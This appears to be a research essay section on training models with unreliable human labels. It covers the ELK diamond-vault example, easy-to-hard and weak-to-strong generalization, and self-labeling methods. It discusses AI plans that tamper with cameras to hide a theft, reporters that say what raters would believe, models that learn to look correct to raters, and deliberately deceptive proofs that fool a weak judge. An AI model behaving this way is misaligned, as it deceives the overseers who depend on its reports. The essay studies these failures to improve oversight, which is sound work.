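*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans tamper with the camera, so the diamond seems safe even after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. The developer therefore trains a second component, the reporter, to use the AI's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

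People can supply reliable answers only for simple plans, so the developer trains the reporter on those. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has inferred about the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers match on simple plans because the person is right about those. When a plan produces footage that hides a theft, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

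In preference training, the corresponding rules are "be correct" and "look correct to the rater". The table shows each rule's average loss in a simple example. The first rule always gives the correct response a 90% chance of winning, and the second predicts how raters choose. On the hard comparisons, assertiveness is unrelated to correctness.

| How raters choose | "Be correct" | "Look correct to the rater" |
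|---|---|---|
| Easy: they pick the correct response 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hard: they flip a coin | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Hard: they pick the assertive response 80% of the time | 1.20 | 0.50 |

Easy comparisons can't separate "be correct" from "look correct to the rater", no matter how many there are. Hard comparisons can, but they favor the wrong rule, "look correct to the rater". This happens even when raters only guess, because that rule also predicts when raters can't tell which answer is correct. Christiano and colleagues likewise point out that if people ever make a mistake in the reporter's training data, the human simulator fits the data better than a reporter that answers truthfully.

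Deleting the hard comparisons leaves only the first row, where the rules tie. The remaining data no longer favors the wrong rule, but it doesn't favor the right one either, so which rule the model learns depends on which is easier to learn.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. They reject a training method if they can find any plausible case in which it fails, so their argument shows that a reporter could learn the wrong rule, not that it probably would. Still, that possibility is hard to rule out. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend heavily on the AI's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would consider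 possible.

### How far easy training carries

The most encouraging evidence for dropping hard labels comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They gave models correct answers to easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and calculated

(accuracy with easy data − accuracy with no data) / (accuracy with hard data − accuracy with no data)

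The result was usually between 70% and 100%. For example, the open model Mixtral did almost as well on college questions after seeing ten third-grade questions as after seeing ten college ones. Hase and colleagues also found that easy data can be the better choice when hard labels cost more or contain more errors.

This is mild evidence against the pessimistic reading of the vault example. A model shown only third-grade questions could have learned to answer as a third-grader would, which fits those questions as well as answering correctly does, but it mostly didn't. However, the experiment didn't reward answers for impressing a grader, and its hard questions were no harder than college level, which isn't hard for current models.

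Later results are less consistent. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote worse solutions when it moved from easy training problems to hard test problems, or the reverse. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, summarise the earlier paper as finding that reward models can carry over what they learn from easy problems, though the models that write solutions may not. If that holds generally, it helps RLHF, where the reward model has to score responses that no rater has judged. The 2024 paper also found that reinforcement learning on easy tasks worked better than on hard tasks alone.

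Kordi and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. They sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of models had answered them, then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. They conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how well training on easy tasks generalizes to harder ones.

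But Kordi and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Hase's measure divides the gain from easy data by the gain from hard data, so a small gain from easy data can still count as a success if hard data doesn't help much either. Some of Kordi's training sets were also tiny, with about 130 school mathematics problems per level and about 75 questions per level in another benchmark. The models had already been through instruction training, and on one set of science questions, further training made almost no difference at any distance, which suggests that they had little left to learn from it.

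"Hard" here also means hard for models. In most of the benchmarks, human measures of difficulty such as school grade and question length correlated little with how hard the questions were for models. This helps the case for dropping labels, because some items that raters can't judge may be no harder for the model than items they can. But a question's grade level is only a rough guide to how accurately a rater would judge two answers to it in ten minutes.

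Chess provides a better measure, because a puzzle's rating reflects how people did on it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models on the correct first moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

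### Strong models trained on weak labels

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI bear on the case for keeping bad labels. The researchers trained a small model on gold labels to stand in for the raters, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on gold labels to set a ceiling, and measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and that ceiling the strong model recovered when it learned from the small model's labels.

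On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. A strong model can therefore learn from labels with many errors and still do better than whoever supplied them, presumably because it already knows much of the task and needs the labels only to identify what the task is.

The results were much worse on the comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models, where the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the difference between its weak supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, the strong model would be right 62% of the time. When there was a large gap between the two models, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the model had seen all the data once. The strong model also tended to agree with its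 supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it was copying some of the supervisor's errors.

Burns's team tried to reduce this copying with a loss that trains the model towards a mixture of the label and the model's own current prediction, with up to 75% of the weight on the prediction. If the rater picks Proof B but the model favors Proof A, the training target can be 75% Proof A. On the language tasks with the largest gap between supervisor and student, this raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. But if the model already favors Proof B, the same loss reinforces its mistake. None of the team's methods came close to closing the gap in reward modeling.

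They also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. This gives some support for dropping labels near chance and keeping the rest. However, the supervisors' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, whereas a rater misled by an assertive proof may be confident and wrong.

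The theoretical paper *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly finds that the weak supervisor's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) limit what the strong model can learn, and that training the strong model for too long makes it overfit to the supervisor's errors.

Human errors may be easier to copy than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, whereas their own strong models may have had no particular reason to represent a weaker model's habits. A language model has read a lot of human reasoning, including bad reasoning, so it could easily learn to give answers that look correct to the rater.

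### Comparisons that nobody has to judge

A developer can sometimes tell which response is probably better without asking a rater. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) generated one response to each prompt with a 3-billion-parameter model and another with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. They always marked the larger model's response as better, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on these comparisons.

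The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The model that wrote the preferred responses scored only 57.5, so the improvement can't have come from imitation alone. Some of the improvement was in mathematics with definite answers, where accuracy on one benchmark rose from 31.2% to 42.6%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on its standard dataset, for which much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them, raised its average to 63.0.

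The direction of the comparison mattered. In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer its own responses to those of a weaker model, and its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2.

This suggests a way to get accurate labels for hard items. A developer could take a valid proof and replace one step with a circular one, instead of asking a rater to compare two unfamiliar proofs. The label is then right even if raters would perform at chance on the pair. Geng and colleagues suggest targeted corruptions of this kind, though their main experiments relied on differences in model size. The main drawback is that a developer can insert only the kinds of error someone has thought of.

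In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model had been writing about six headings per response, and afterwards it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training exaggerated the difference between the responses instead of teaching the model to copy the better one. If the better responses in a dataset are also longer or more assertive, training could exaggerate those differences too.

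Geng and colleagues prove a version of their result for a simple classifier, which explains when this is a danger. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the truth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The teachers supply the preferred and rejected answers. Training on them can improve the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀s

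where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, which makes the α values about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The left side is then 0.096. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, s is 0 and the student can improve, even though both teachers are less accurate. If instead the better teacher makes some of the same mistakes as the student and the worse teacher doesn't, the condition fails once the correlation between the better teacher's errors and the student's is above about 0.25.

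The proof assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, which hardly overlap in a model with thousands of dimensions. But language models trained on similar text probably make correlated mistakes. If they share a bias toward assertive but invalid proofs, training on comparisons between a better model and a worse one could reinforce it.

### Labels from the model itself

A more radical option is to do without outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that fit together, according to a model that has had no training beyond predicting text. (The same lead author was responsible for the experiment on whether RLHF misleads raters.) They give each possible set of labels a score:

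score = α × (sum of log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept, such as mathematical correctness. The second penalises contradictions, such as saying both that A beats B and that B beats A. Without it, the search sometimes gives every example the same label, because that is easy to predict.

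The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

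In the most relevant test, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test questions and only 53.8% on the training examples. The unsupervised method scored about 80%, the same as training on gold labels, and clearly beat prompting the model with the human labels. So a model can contain the information needed to answer questions that raters can barely judge, and bad labels can fail to elicit it.

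The method also scored 77.0% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, including the intermediate steps, against 78.1% with gold labels. On comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 68.0%, against 65.5% with ordinary human labels. But the gold label there was the majority vote of four people, so the higher score may only mean that the method was better at predicting popular choices.

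Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that the model had labeled itself. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better in those last two areas, which is plausible because people can check many of the answers. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the scores wouldn't reflect any errors it shares with either assistant.

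The method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, as they had expected. Hard proofs pose a different risk, because "valid" and "convincing to people" may both be prominent concepts, and labels that consistently follow either one could score highly.

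The method scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where labels based on popular belief would do badly. This suggests that it can tell truth from popular belief. But the model's training data probably contains many corrections of those misconceptions, so the result may not extend to an error in a new proof, which no training text would have corrected. Wen and colleagues also say that people would still need to check whether the model interprets a concept as intended.

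### Why answers that fit together are often right

It may seem odd that a model can improve without any new information about which answers are correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the information was there all along, in what the model learned from its original training text. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + …

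which is the log-probability that the model gives to the whole set.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, 17.5% use mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, and three other combinations of sauces have 17.5% each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers, with a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the best answers together can therefore give a different result from choosing each one separately.

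Wen's method uses a similar measure, in which each label depends on all the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among a family of methods that penalise improbable sets of answers, using the best available approximation to the true distribution of answers gives the highest guaranteed accuracy under one particular bound. In practice, that approximation is a pretrained model. They note that the bound concerns the worst case and may be loose, so the theorem doesn't show that the method outperforms the alternatives on typical problems.

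The researchers also tested whether coherence could help a very weak judge. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to some mathematics problems, along with solutions meant to be incorrect but convincing. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it saw them one at a time. When it saw solutions to related problems together, the honest ones raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did, and measuring this increase helped the judge do better. However, the deceptive solutions came from a prompt, not from training against a judge, and a policy trained that way might learn to make its false solutions consistent.

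One objection is that a set of answers can be coherent but false, like a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model learns enough about the world in pretraining to give most false sets a low score, but they leave open whether that is enough to pick out the true one. Their reply is reasonable for school mathematics but less so for research. According to their analysis, the loss of accuracy can also become arbitrarily large when the new questions are unrelated to what the model learned from labeled data.

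### What accurate labels cost

None of these methods guarantees good behavior on the hardest items, so a developer may want to buy better labels for some of them. The hardest items that raters can still judge better than chance, with whatever help they have, form the oversight frontier, and labels for these items are expensive.

If raters are right with probability p and their errors are independent, one label on an evenly balanced comparison carries

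1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which response is better. A perfectly reliable label carries one bit and a coin flip carries none. The last column of the table shows how many independent votes it takes for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

| Accuracy of one label | Information in one label | Votes needed for a 90% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.001 bits | about 1,025 |
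| 55% | 0.007 bits | about 163 |
| 58% | 0.02 bits | about 63 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1 |

Raters in Carro's debate experiment were right about 58% of the time after reading a debate. At ten minutes a vote, 63 such votes would take more than ten hours. An expert who is right 90% of the time could spend a whole working day on the comparison and still use less labor, though it might not cost less.

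A developer training a reward model doesn't need a reliable verdict on every comparison, because the model can average over many different ones. The total amount of information in the labels matters more. An expert's label carries nearly 30 times as much information as one that is 58% accurate, so it is the better purchase unless it costs nearly 30 times as much. Majority voting needs 63 of the less accurate labels, rather than 30, to match an expert's label because it ignores how close each vote was.

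All of this fails if raters share their errors. Suppose they pick the assertive response 80% of the time, and that response is correct on 63% of items. Their average accuracy is 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 58%, the same as before. But with 63 votes, the assertive response wins almost every time, so the majority is right on only 63% of items, and adding more votes can't raise that figure.

The size of the majorities helps distinguish these cases. Independent raters who are right 58% of the time on every item would split about 37 to 26, while raters who follow assertiveness would split about 50 to 13. If a few gold labels show that average accuracy is only 58%, lopsided votes are a sign that many raters are making the same mistakes. A small pilot could reveal this before the developer pays for thousands of votes that make wrong answers look certain.

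### Dropping the label without dropping the item

Down-weighting gives up on a hard task only if the developer throws away the item along with the label. A developer who distrusts the label on Proof A and Proof B can delete it and keep the proofs. An expert can then judge them, or a rater can try again with the help of a critique or a debate, both of which have sometimes made people more accurate. The model can also label the proofs itself, as in Wen's method, although someone should check a sample of its labels.

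Some hard items may be more useful for testing the model than for training it. The most informative are those where experts can establish the answer but ordinary raters usually get it wrong. On easy items, a reward model that has learned to favor correct responses makes the same choices as one that has learned to favor what looks correct to raters, but on these hard items they make opposite choices. A reward model that scores the correct response higher on 40 out of 50 of these hard items isn't merely predicting raters. If it does so on only 10, the developer knows that its good results on easy items are misleading.

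At ten expert hours each, 50 items would take 500 hours. That is a lot of work for 50 labels, but it is worth doing to avoid training a model on the wrong rule. The developer must keep these items out of training, or the model could learn the answers without changing its behavior on similar items. The developer also needs to replace the set as models improve, since a stronger model may make mistakes that the old items don't contain.

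For training, it makes sense to spend the labeling budget first on items just beyond what unaided raters can judge. Kordi's results and the chess puzzles both suggest that training carries over best to items of similar difficulty, so labels for these items might help with slightly harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried a related approach in which each model labeled data for a somewhat larger one, instead of going directly from the weakest to the strongest. This helped in chess, but made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modeling. A developer therefore can't assume that a series of small steps will reach the hardest items.

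When even experts with help are guessing, the developer can't buy accurate labels. Deleting the comparisons is sensible in that case, but the developer should consider removing the same kinds of prompt from reinforcement learning too. Otherwise, the policy will train against scores on tasks where nobody has checked what the reward model rewards.
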